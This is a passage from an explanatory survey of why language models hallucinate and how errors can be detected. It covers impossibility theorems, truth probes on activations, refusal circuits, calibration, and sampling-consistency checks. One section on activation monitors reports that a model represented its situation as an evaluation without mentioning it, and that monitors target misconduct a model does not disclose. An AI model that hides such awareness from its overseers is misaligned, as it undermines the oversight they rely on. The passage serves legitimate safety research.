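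The theorem depends heavily on the assumption, taken from Kalai and Vempala, that all statements missing from the data are equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can get new sums right. The theorem therefore does not show that all generalisation leads to error.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to control. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on lists that gave an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. By changing how often facts recurred, they raised the singleton rate, the share of facts seen only once, from 0% to 100%. Hallucinations rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 50% of the output. That is half the increase the singleton rate alone would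 suggest, but the bound also subtracts miscalibration, which rose too. They use the bound as a guide and do not check it term by term.

Miao and Kearns also made models miscalibrated on purpose by repeating some of the training examples. They trained a small Google model, T5-Small, on invented biographies with a once-seen share of about 28%. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training, the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about level, whereas it would have kept improving without the repetition. But in two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. The experiments support the predicted trade-off, but they don't show that the method would work for large assistants. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts unprompted.

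### Detecting errors from true examples alone

Even if errors are hard to avoid, a separate program might catch them. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues study this possibility in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), using a setting that E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967. According to *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025), one of Gold's aims was to formalise how children acquire language.

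In Gold's setting, a language is any set of strings. A learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which is the target, K. An adversary presents the strings in K one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, but must eventually present every one. After each string, the learner guesses which candidate is K. The learner identifies K in the limit if its guesses are all correct from some point on, although it may never determine that it has reached that point.

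Karbasi and colleagues interpret K as the set of true statements and add a set G, which contains everything the model can output. A detector sees true statements one at a time and, after each, must decide whether G contains anything outside K. It may ask whether a string belongs to G or to a particular candidate for K, but not whether the string belongs to K itself. It succeeds if, for every K on the list of candidates, every G and every order of the true statements, its answers are all right from some point on. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for exactly those lists that allow identification.

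A program that can identify K can also detect false outputs. It compares more and more of the model's outputs with its current guess at K, and any false output will eventually turn up. To prove the converse, suppose we have a detector and want to identify K. We discard each candidate that lacks one of the examples, then give each remaining candidate to the detector as if it were a model's output. The detector will eventually flag any candidate that contains something outside K. Our guess is the first candidate on the list that passes both tests, and in the end it settles on K.

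If each candidate on the list consists of the multiples of some number i, the target is easy to identify from the greatest common divisor of the examples. As the examples 12, 18 and 10 arrive, the divisor drops from 12 to 6 to 2. It can drop only finitely many times, and it ends at the target's i.

For a hard list, take {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all positive integers. Let the model's outputs be all positive integers. The model hallucinates if K is one of the finite sets, but not if K is the infinite one. An adversary can defeat any detector as follows:

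1. Present 1 again and again, as if K were {1}, until the detector reports a hallucination.
2. Present 2 again and again until the detector next reports a hallucination, then do the same with 3, 4 and so on.
3. If the detector stops reporting hallucinations while the adversary is presenting some number n, keep presenting n forever.

If the adversary stays at n, K is {1, …, n}, the model hallucinates, and the detector misses it forever. Otherwise the adversary goes through all the positive integers, so K is the infinite set, the model does not hallucinate, and the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms. Asking questions cannot help the detector, because the answers about G and the candidates are the same whichever set K turns out to be.

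Dana Angluin later worked out which lists allow identification. Each language on the list must have a finite set of examples that is not fully contained in any other language on the list that is a subset of the first. A list containing the set of all positive integers and every set {1, …, n} fails this condition, because any finite set of positive integers fits inside some {1, …, n}. Most lists of interest to language theorists also fail it.

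The result changes if every string, including the false ones, eventually arrives with a correct label, "true" or "false". The detector then reports a hallucination once it finds a string labelled false among the model's outputs, and reports none until then. If K is {1, 2, 3}, the detector is wrong until 4 arrives labelled false, and right from then on. The same method works for every countable collection of languages, meaning any collection we can arrange in a list.

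Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training on human feedback. But their detector doesn't provide a general way to recognise falsehoods. It only checks whether the model would produce statements that someone has already labelled false. It also gives a single result for the whole model, while a user wants to know which claims to believe. If a model gives every string some probability, that result is known in advance, because the model can produce any falsehood. Karbasi and colleagues suggest that later work could try to detect whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some level.

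In this setting, producing true statements is easier than detecting false ones. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that for every countable collection of infinite languages, a program can learn to output only new members of K from some point on. This is compatible with the Is-It-Valid reduction, in which generating is at least as hard as classifying, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's program can avoid errors by keeping to part of K, whereas a base model has to match the whole range of its training text.

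### Is hallucination inevitable?

A third argument uses the theory of computation. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a model as a program that returns an answer to every input. They represent the truth as a computable function f that gives the only correct answer to each input. A model hallucinates with respect to f if it answers at least one input incorrectly no matter how long it trains on correct examples.

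The proof uses diagonalisation, Georg Cantor's method for showing that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of the models, h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, with each stage of training as a separate entry, and a list of the possible inputs, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then defines the correct answers so that f(s₀) differs from h₀'s answer to s₀, f(s₁) differs from h₁'s answer to s₁, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong on at least one input. If f(sᵢ) instead differs from the answers of all the models up to hᵢ, each model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. Xu and colleagues apply this argument to one model at a time and conclude that no computable model can keep itself from hallucinating.

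But the proof constructs f to contradict the models, so it shows that for every model there is some possible truth the model gets wrong, not that every model is wrong about our world. Xu and colleagues argue that the formal world is part of the real one, but this does not show that the questions people ask have answers of the kind the proof requires. Similarly, a pocket calculator's inability to compute some functions is no reason to distrust its sums.

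The halting problem gives a better argument for inevitability, because its correct answers do not depend on the model. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model that answers every such question with yes or no must be wrong infinitely often. If it made only finitely many errors, a programmer could add a table of corrections and get the program that Turing ruled out.

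Mohsin and colleagues also call hallucination-free models "mathematically impossible", which does not follow if a model may abstain. Their version of the diagonal argument contains a mistake. To give each model infinitely many errors, they assign input number k to model number k mod (k + 1), but this is always k, so the construction guarantees only one error per model. Xu and colleagues' construction does guarantee infinitely many.

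Kalai and colleagues reply to the inevitability claim with a counterexample. Their system uses a calculator for simple sums and a database of correct answers to certain questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold. It answers "I don't know" to everything else, so it never produces a falsehood. This does not conflict with their own theorem, because the system is badly calibrated in the sense of the Is-It-Valid bound.

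It also doesn't refute the diagonal theorem, because Xu and colleagues count any output other than f(s) as a hallucination, including "I don't know" where f has a definite answer. But they also write that a model that never answers never hallucinates. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether an abstention is an error. For a user who wants to avoid false statements, it usually isn't, though a system that abstains on nearly everything is of little use.

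Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, give another answer to the claim, which is that a model can be wrong on infinitely many inputs and still hardly ever be wrong in use. Suppose that users send the first input on an infinite list with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. A model that fails on every input after the twentieth fails on infinitely many inputs, but users see a failure only about once in a million questions.

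Suzuki and colleagues prove that a suitable training method can make the probability of hallucination as small as we like, given enough good data and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. They assume no pattern in the truth, so the data must in effect cover nearly everything users will ask. This fits the singleton theorem, in which errors come from questions the data don't answer.

Xu and colleagues also list tasks that are hard to compute, such as the subset-sum problem, in which a model must decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. If no efficient method exists, a model that works within tight time limits will get some cases wrong. But checking an answer can be much easier than finding one, so a limit on finding answers does not always apply to checking them. Anyone can verify a proposed subset by adding it up. No program can decide for every statement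 of first-order logic whether it follows from given premises, but a proof checker can decide whether a particular proof is correct.

### Assumptions, and systems with tools

The theorems differ in what they assume about prompts, data and time.

| Result | Prompts | Data | Scope of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Vempala | None | True statements only | Calibrated models trained on a finite sample |
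| Kalai and colleagues | Included | Valid replies only | Any base model, but informative only if δ is small |
| Karbasi and colleagues | None | Every true statement eventually appears | A detector's verdicts in the limit |
| Xu and colleagues | Included | Correct answers only | Every computable model, for some possible truth |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Included | Good and plentiful | Suitable training methods |

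Kalai and colleagues' lower bound assumes clean training data. Real data contain errors, which they expect to raise error rates, so the assumption favors the model. Clean data matter more for detection with labels. If someone mislabels a true statement as false and the model can output it, Karbasi and colleagues' detector will raise a false alarm forever. They leave the effect of such mistakes open. Their results hold only in the limit, so they give no number of examples after which a user could trust the verdict.

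The Is-It-Valid inequality holds for any distribution over replies, but it is less informative about deployed assistants because post-training does not aim only at a low cross-entropy loss, so δ need not be small. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write that aligned models should be poorly calibrated because they should not hallucinate. They attribute the remaining errors partly to tests that reward guessing, and propose different scoring.

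The singleton theorem requires that the model have no information about an answer missing from its training data. Once a search has put a library record into the model's input, that condition no longer holds for the title in the record. Karbasi and colleagues' negative result likewise wouldn't apply to a detector that could look up any statement in a complete and correct reference work, because such a detector could compare the model's outputs with K directly. Real reference works are incomplete and sometimes wrong, and the theorems don't cover how a model chooses among them.

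Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem for individual models is "inapplicable" when a model receives outside knowledge about f. For some tools, they concede too much. A model with a fixed calculator is still a computable program, so the diagonal argument still yields some function that the pair gets wrong. A thermometer or an up-to-date register is different because the information it provides depends on the facts in question. None of these theorems gives an error rate for an assistant that searches, runs programs and sometimes abstains. That rate depends on how often its sources contain the answer, how accurately it reads them, and whether it abstains when the answer is missing.

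## Whether a model's internal state separates true from false

The small network that learned to predict Othello moves formed a representation of the board. A large language model might likewise represent which statements are true, even if it sometimes writes false ones. To find out, researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a text and producing probabilities for the next token. The model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of these numbers for every token.

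### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that takes such a list as input and returns, for example, the probability that a statement is true. Researchers build one in four steps:

1. Collect statements that they know to be true or false.
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer and token. This is often the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole statement.
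3. Fit the classifier to predict the labels from the activations, leaving the language model unchanged.
4. Test the classifier on statements about topics that it did not see during fitting.

Many probes are linear. They compute

P(true) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is an equally long list of weights, b is a constant and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a statement lies along it. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark introduced mass-mean probing, which sets w to the average activations of the true statements minus those of the false ones. If there were only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones, w would be (2, 0) and the probe would ignore the second number.

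Simple classifiers are preferable here. A powerful one might work out the answer from pieces of information that the model itself never combines.

### The first truth probes

Keeping track of whether a text is true can help a language model predict what comes next. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, give the example of a text that says the sun orbits the Earth. It may go on to call this a past misconception, while a text that gets the fact right is more likely to move on to other planets. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, reproduced the effect in a one-layer network. In their training data, true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The network first memorised individual facts and much later learned to separate true from false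 along a direction in its activations, which improved its predictions.

Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 short statements on six topics. They took most of them from tables and made false versions by changing a value, for example replacing the 1 in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" with another element's number. They recorded 4,096 activations per statement from each of two Meta models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B. They then trained a small neural network on the activations for five topics and had it classify statements on the sixth as true or false, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

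| Topic left out of training | OPT-6.7b, layer 20 | Llama 2 7B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81% | 92% |
| Inventions | 73% | 89% |
| Chemical elements | 62% | 69% |
| Animals | 61% | 78% |
| Companies | 81% | 87% |
| Scientific facts | 68% | 83% |
| Average | 71% | 83% |

The table gives the result from the best of five layers for each model, which slightly overstates how well the method works. The other four layers of Llama 2 averaged between 71% and 81%. But the same kind of classifier scored only 54% when it used BERT's representations of the sentences, so the wording was little help in telling true statements from false ones. OPT itself also scored about 54% when asked to label the statements after a few worked examples.

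The probe did worse on 245 sentences that OPT had written. At its best layer, it classified 64% correctly and accepted too many sentences as true. Moving the cutoff raised accuracy to 71%. GPT-4, when asked to mark the same sentences true or false, agreed with the human labels 84% of the time. Some of those labels were debatable. For example, the judges marked as false a sentence giving Lima one hour of sunshine a day, although Azaria and Mitchell note that this is true in winter.

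A year earlier, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to find truth without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, answers each question both "Yes" and "No" and records the activations for both versions. It first removes the average difference between the two groups, so that the probe cannot simply read the answer word. It then looks for a direction whose probabilities for the two versions, p⁺ and p⁻, make this loss small:

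[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, since exactly one version is true. The second penalizes the uninformative answer of 0.5 for both, which would add 0.25 to the loss, while 0.9 and 0.1 would add only 0.01. A probe that labeled every true statement false and every false statement true would have the same loss, so someone still has to work out which end of the direction means "true". According to Azaria and Mitchell, the method improved accuracy by only about 4% over asking the model directly.

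The method can also find the wrong feature because, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out, the most prominent remaining difference between the two versions of an answer need not be knowledge. Suppose every question comes with the opinion of a character called Alice. Exactly one version of each answer agrees with Alice, so a probe for Alice's opinion satisfies the loss perfectly.

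Marks and Tegmark returned to labelled statements but used simpler probes and larger models. They found directions that carried over from one kind of statement to another, and concluded that large enough models represent truth linearly. In 2024, Hadas Orgad and colleagues used probes to detect errors in models' own answers. The signal was strongest at the tokens containing the answer, such as the name of a city within a longer sentence, so a probe that reads only the last token can miss much of it. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report in *Correctness Is a Direction* that Orgad and colleagues' probes transferred between similar tasks, such as two kinds of factual recall, but failed between very different ones. Orgad and colleagues inferred that models have several notions of truthfulness and no universal one.

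### Truth, or something that goes with it

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann gave the best-known objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They argued that a probe may track a property that correlates with truth in the test data, such as how common a statement is. The objection is serious for statements built from tables. "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" combines two names that often appear together, while the false statements combine names that seldom do, so a probe that detected only familiar pairings would appear to detect truth.

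In Azaria and Mitchell's examples, their probe's score does not simply follow the probability OPT gives a sentence, but it can change sharply with wording. OPT gives "The Earth is flat" a far higher probability than "The world is round and rotates", yet the probe scored the first at 0.03 and the second at 0.62. It gave 0.99 to the statement that Kevin Durant is a basketball player, but only 0.05 when the rare word "basketeer" replaced "basketball player".

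Negation provides a sharper test, because the word "not" reverses the truth of a statement but leaves the pairing of names intact. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) fitted probes to simple affirmative statements at each layer of a model. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning that they ranked nearly every false statement as more credible than the true ones. We would expect this if they had learned to recognise familiar pairings. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement well, a difference that a test on affirmative statements alone would not have shown.

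Comparisons of numbers can mislead in a similar way. A probe fitted to sentences of the form "x is larger than y" might learn only to recognise a larger first number, and it would then get every "smaller than" sentence wrong. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's probes with a classifier that uses only the wording. When trained on "larger than" sentences and tested on "smaller than" ones, the wording classifier scored 0%, the probe for a model with 13 billion parameters 7%, and the probe for one with 70 billion 55%. The smaller model's probe had evidently learned something close to the shortcut. When the training set included both kinds of comparison, the shortcut no longer worked, and both probes classified Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, compared with 49% for the wording classifier.

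How well a truth probe works on a new domain depends on the domain. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and on several kinds of lying. Most probes transferred between domains, but not to sycophantic lying, meaning false statements made to please the user. The angle between two probes' directions, suitably measured, almost perfectly predicted how well one would do on the other's domain. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have both general and specialised truth directions. They also found that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic lying further from those of other kinds of lying, so a probe trained on a base model's plain facts may be least useful for detecting an assistant's sycophantic lies.

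Researchers can also change a model's activations and see whether its answers change. Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations of false statements along the truth direction, which made the model more likely to label them true, and shifted those of true statements the opposite way. This is evidence that the model's answers depend on the direction. However, the direction might represent whether a statement is commonly made rather than whether it is true, since shifting activations along either kind of direction might change the answers in the same way.

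### Checking claims from activations alone

Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) tested the older probes much more widely in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*. They used nine datasets of atomic claims, some written by people and some by models. These included claims about obscure subjects and claims in 25 languages. They fitted most of the trainable methods to claims from only one of the datasets. Their own method, INTRA, computes a truth score at each layer in the middle third of the model and combines the scores with fitted weights. The table gives average AUROC across three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, except in the last row.

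| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Asking the model, with search results | 0.775 |
| INTRA | 0.733 |
| Asking the model, without search | 0.720 |
| Probability of the claim's text | 0.688 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | 0.680 |
| Marks and Tegmark's probe | 0.678 |
| Contrast-consistent search, adapted | 0.657 |
| Asking GPT-4.1, without search | 0.840 |

An AUROC of 0.733 is well above chance but too low for a checker used alone. However, INTRA matched the search-based method on Llama 3.1 while using about a twentieth of the computing time.

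These results also weaken the early papers' suggestion that a model can hold knowledge it is unable to report. In 2023 a probe could recover much more from OPT than asking it did. With newer models, asking works about as well as the best probe, and the larger GPT-4.1 does better when asked than any probe does on the small models. Part of the original gap probably arose because OPT interpreted the request poorly.

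Vazhentsev and colleagues suspect that researchers have tuned their methods to a few widely used sets of simple statements. They say that Marks and Tegmark's probe, in particular, fails on everything but its original data. Their own averages are better than that description suggests. The probe reached 0.733 on Phi-4-mini, ahead of INTRA's 0.695, but only 0.587 on Ministral. In these figures, its main weakness is that its performance varies with the model.

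A probe may also predict whether an answer will be right by detecting how hard the question is, which is often clear from its wording. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared such a probe with predictions from features of the prompt, including a rough category of difficulty. Using the model's activations improved accuracy by 2.4 percentage points overall, less than the variation between test runs, and made predictions about obscure subjects slightly worse. The paper's explanation is that refusal is determined inside the model, so the activations must carry that information, whereas correctness also depends on the world, and the model may not represent it.

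*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found a small but consistent benefit from adding activations to signals from the model's output. AUROC rose by 0.03 for Qwen and 0.06 for Llama on multiple-choice questions. The gains were below 0.005 on questions about whether an identifier exists in a database, where the output signals were already close to perfect. For Qwen, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 on these questions.

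Activations may be more useful where a model's written answers are poor. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model fitted to activations and a few dozen known values often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. The approach also beat the written answers on statistics for which it had received no known values, which would be hard to explain if the known values helped only by correcting a consistent bias.

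### From a probe's verdict to the model's

Suppose a probe passed all these tests and reached an AUROC of 0.95 on new topics. The model and probe together would be a good checker, because their verdicts would depend reliably on whether claims were true. This result would also refute the view that a model trained on text encodes no difference between true and false. But it would not show that the model can verify claims unaided, because researchers would have supplied the labels, chosen the layer and set the cutoff, and the model might not use the same information when it writes. Orgad and colleagues found cases in which a model's activations indicated the right answer while it consistently produced a wrong one.

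Such a probe could only use information the model has, so with an older model it should classify the outdated Tokyo answer about the Olympics as true. If the people who write the labels share a misconception, a probe that fits those labels perfectly has learned their beliefs, including the misconception.

If an obscure person's birthday was not in the training data, the model's activations cannot contain it. But they can still reflect that the name is unfamiliar, which is reason enough for the model not to answer.

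### Familiar names

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a mechanism of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers broke the model's activations into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. They found that features for declining to answer are active by default when someone asks the assistant a question, and that "known entity" features, which respond to familiar names, suppress them. The model therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays but declines for Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When they switched on the known-entity features for the Batkin question, the model replied that he plays chess.

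The same mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but cannot recall the fact requested. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. According to Anthropic, recognising the name suppressed the refusal even though the model could not recall a suitable paper. Recognising a name is therefore a poor substitute for verification, because the name is equally familiar whether a claim about Karpathy is true or false.

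### The commit–abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, asked why models answer when they have signs that they shouldn't. They used questions that a model ought to decline. Some have no definite answer, some come with a passage that does not contain it, and some require several documents, one of which is missing. Just before the model writes its first token, they compare its logits, the scores that it converts into probabilities:

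Δ = highest logit for starting an answer − highest logit for starting an abstention

If Δ is positive, the model leans towards answering. Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. Δ also tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27% of them. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe this kind of hallucination as a failure of control rather than knowledge.

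Apart from a constant, Δ is the sum of contributions from the model's components. To find the ones that matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each component a gate that could reduce its output. They trained the gates to raise Δ for answerable questions and lower it for unanswerable ones, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close them all. The circuit consists of the components whose gates went against the added pressure, typically about 5% of the total. Those labelled as promoting an answer were more common in earlier layers, and those labelled as promoting abstention came later. On this account, the components that promote abstention act too late and too weakly.

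The two labels are only approximate. A gate tends to stay open if its component adds more to Δ for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones. A component that only lowers Δ for unanswerable questions meets that condition, so the method would label it as promoting answers. This could explain a result that Nguyen and colleagues call counterintuitive. When they removed the "answer" components, far more cases switched from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than the reverse (3.4%), and Δ became much worse at separating the two kinds of question.

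Amplifying the components up to threefold had effects closer to what their labels suggest. Amplifying the "abstention" group cut the share of unanswerable questions that models answered from 30% to 20%, but increased needless abstentions from 32% to 42%. A fixed increase in caution therefore mostly changes how readily models abstain, rather than how well they distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

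A small network that took the components' individual contributions as input chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of Δ. It also cut needless abstentions to 13%. The same kind of network did no better than Δ when given an equal number of randomly chosen components, so the improvement depended on which components were used. The gains were about half as large on two datasets that the network had not seen.

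These findings concern questions that the model should not answer. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, and there is no reason to expect a detector of unanswerable questions to flag them.

### Monitors that read activations

Developers also read activations because a model's written reasoning may leave out what matters. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted from trying to explain networks completely to developing tools that can help with safety within about 18 months. Its monitors are mainly meant to detect misconduct that a model does not mention, rather than factual errors, but both tasks raise the problem of establishing what an activation represents.

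One such tool translates activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented its situation as an evaluation without mentioning this in its output. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly require faithful descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools of this kind, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

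## Whether a model's confidence and consistency reveal its errors

Probes need access to a model's activations, which the companies behind most large assistants do not give to outsiders. Users can still look for signs of error in a model's output by reading its token probabilities where the developer provides them, asking the model how sure it is, or asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. These methods do not require documents or a search engine.

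### Token probabilities and P(True)

In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), Jiang, Araki and colleagues tested T5, BART and GPT-2 and found that the probabilities these models assigned to their answers did not match how often the answers were right.

Two years later, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported much more success with Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. Much depended on the format of the question. When a model answers freely, its probability is split among wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington", but if the prompt lists the options as (A), (B) and (C), the model can answer with a single letter. In that format, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests. Replacing one option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration, so the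 models probably succeeded partly by comparing the options rather than judging each on its own.

Kadavath and colleagues showed the model a question with one proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They called the probability the model gave to (A) P(True), and measured it for the model's own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic and programming problems. The largest model's answers were far more likely to be right when P(True) was above 0.5 than they were overall. The method worked best when the prompt contained worked examples and, for short answers, also listed several other answers the model had given to the same question. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5.

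Models of every size could classify answers from smaller models more easily. A model's own errors are harder for it to spot because it rates them as plausible. The Is-It-Valid inequality does not cover these errors, because its guarantee that a good base model can recognise errors applies only to errors picked at random.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly, a score they call P(IK), for "I know". After training on trivia, the largest model's score had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. On other tasks, the AUROC ranged from 0.61 for completing stories to 0.93 for arithmetic. The score rose when the prompt included a document relevant to the question. To test whether the score only reflected how hard a question is for any model, the researchers compared two models of similar ability that had trained on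 different text. A model's scores predicted its own results somewhat better than the other model's.

A user who can't see a model's probabilities can ask it to give its confidence as a percentage. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 study showing that fine-tuning can teach a model to state useful probability estimates, and a later study by another group finding that the confidence models state is often too high.

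### Calibration after post-training

Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with base models. When they tried models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, calibration looked very poor. This kind of training concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward, so a model may give 99% probability to answers that are right 88% of the time. OpenAI reported the same problem in 2023. GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but post-training made it much less so.

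Some miscalibration is easy to correct with temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. If the logit for "true" is 5 higher than the logit for "false", the model gives "true" a probability of 99.3%. With T = 2.5, the difference shrinks to 2 and the probability to 88.1%. Kadavath and colleagues found that T = 2.5 largely fixed calibration on three tests. On true-or-false questions, temperature scaling does not change how answers rank by probability, so it cannot improve AUROC.

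Someone has to choose T, usually with labelled examples, and the choice can greatly affect calibration. In *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024) found that, for one way of scoring Llama 2's yes/no answers, calibration was best at a temperature of about 1.8 and quickly got worse above or below it. They got better results with a more flexible correction, but that also needs labelled examples that resemble the questions the model will be asked.

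Calibration also varies between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on US medical licensing questions. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 0.96, the answer was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers were right 55% of the time at a similar probability.

More recently, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why base models are calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, they sampled many answers to a question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They defined the model's confidence as the share of samples in the largest group. Across Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models that answered directly were reliably well calibrated by this measure, although nobody had trained them to be.

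Their explanation resembles Kalai and colleagues' reason for expecting a small δ, that training should remove any gap a simple adjustment of the probabilities could close. But the model can make this adjustment only if it can tell, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to reach each answer. This is hard when the answer depends on reasoning it has not written yet. Nakkiran and colleagues found, as they predicted, that calibration broke down when models reasoned step by step, and also after instruction training with reinforcement learning. They have proved only parts of the explanation, and the experiments support the rest.

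Studies disagree about the effect of post-training. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compares Qwen3 models before and after post-training and finds that the post-trained versions are better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The improvement appeared with three measures of uncertainty and at every model size. The two studies measured confidence differently, and post-training varies between models, so both results may be right for the models tested.

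A base model can help restore calibration that post-training has hurt. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports that Gemma-3-12B, a much smaller base model, helped reduce GPT-4o's expected calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence. *DiCal* (2026), which proposes another such correction, warns that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong.

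### Agreement between samples

Researchers can look for errors without token probabilities by asking a model the same question repeatedly and comparing its answers. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages about 238 subjects, mostly people, and then sampled 20 more passages on each. Another model judged whether each sample supported each sentence in the original passage, and the sentence's score was the share of samples that did not. If GPT-3 had learned about a person, the samples should contain the same facts, whereas invented details should vary between samples.

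People had labelled all 1,908 sentences, and 73% contained errors. The table shows average precision, which is the share of selected sentences that belong to the class, averaged over all cutoffs. Random selection would score the class's share of the data.

| Method | Finding false sentences | Finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 73.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities | 83.2 | 54.0 |
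| Agreement with 20 samples | 93.4 | 67.1 |
| Comparison with Wikipedia's opening paragraph | 93.6 | 73.1 |

Agreement was a better guide to accuracy than GPT-3's own probabilities. It found false sentences nearly as well as comparison with a real source did, but was clearly worse at finding accurate ones. The results for false sentences look impressive partly because so many of the sentences were false. Current models make far fewer errors in short biographies of people with long Wikipedia articles, so the same method would start from a much lower base rate of false sentences.

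The results in the table used ChatGPT to compare the samples. When GPT-3 compared its own samples, its scores for whole passages correlated with human judgements almost as well (0.73, against 0.76 for ChatGPT, with four samples each). Manakul and colleagues also estimated GPT-3's uncertainty from the token probabilities of a different model, LLaMA, but this worked much less well. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later related method, counts words with nearly the same meaning together, so a sample that only uses a synonym does not count against a sentence.

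### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) measure disagreement among a model's answers with a single number in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They use it to look for confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning the model might have answered differently with another random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.

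The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten.
2. Group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. Another language model decides this.
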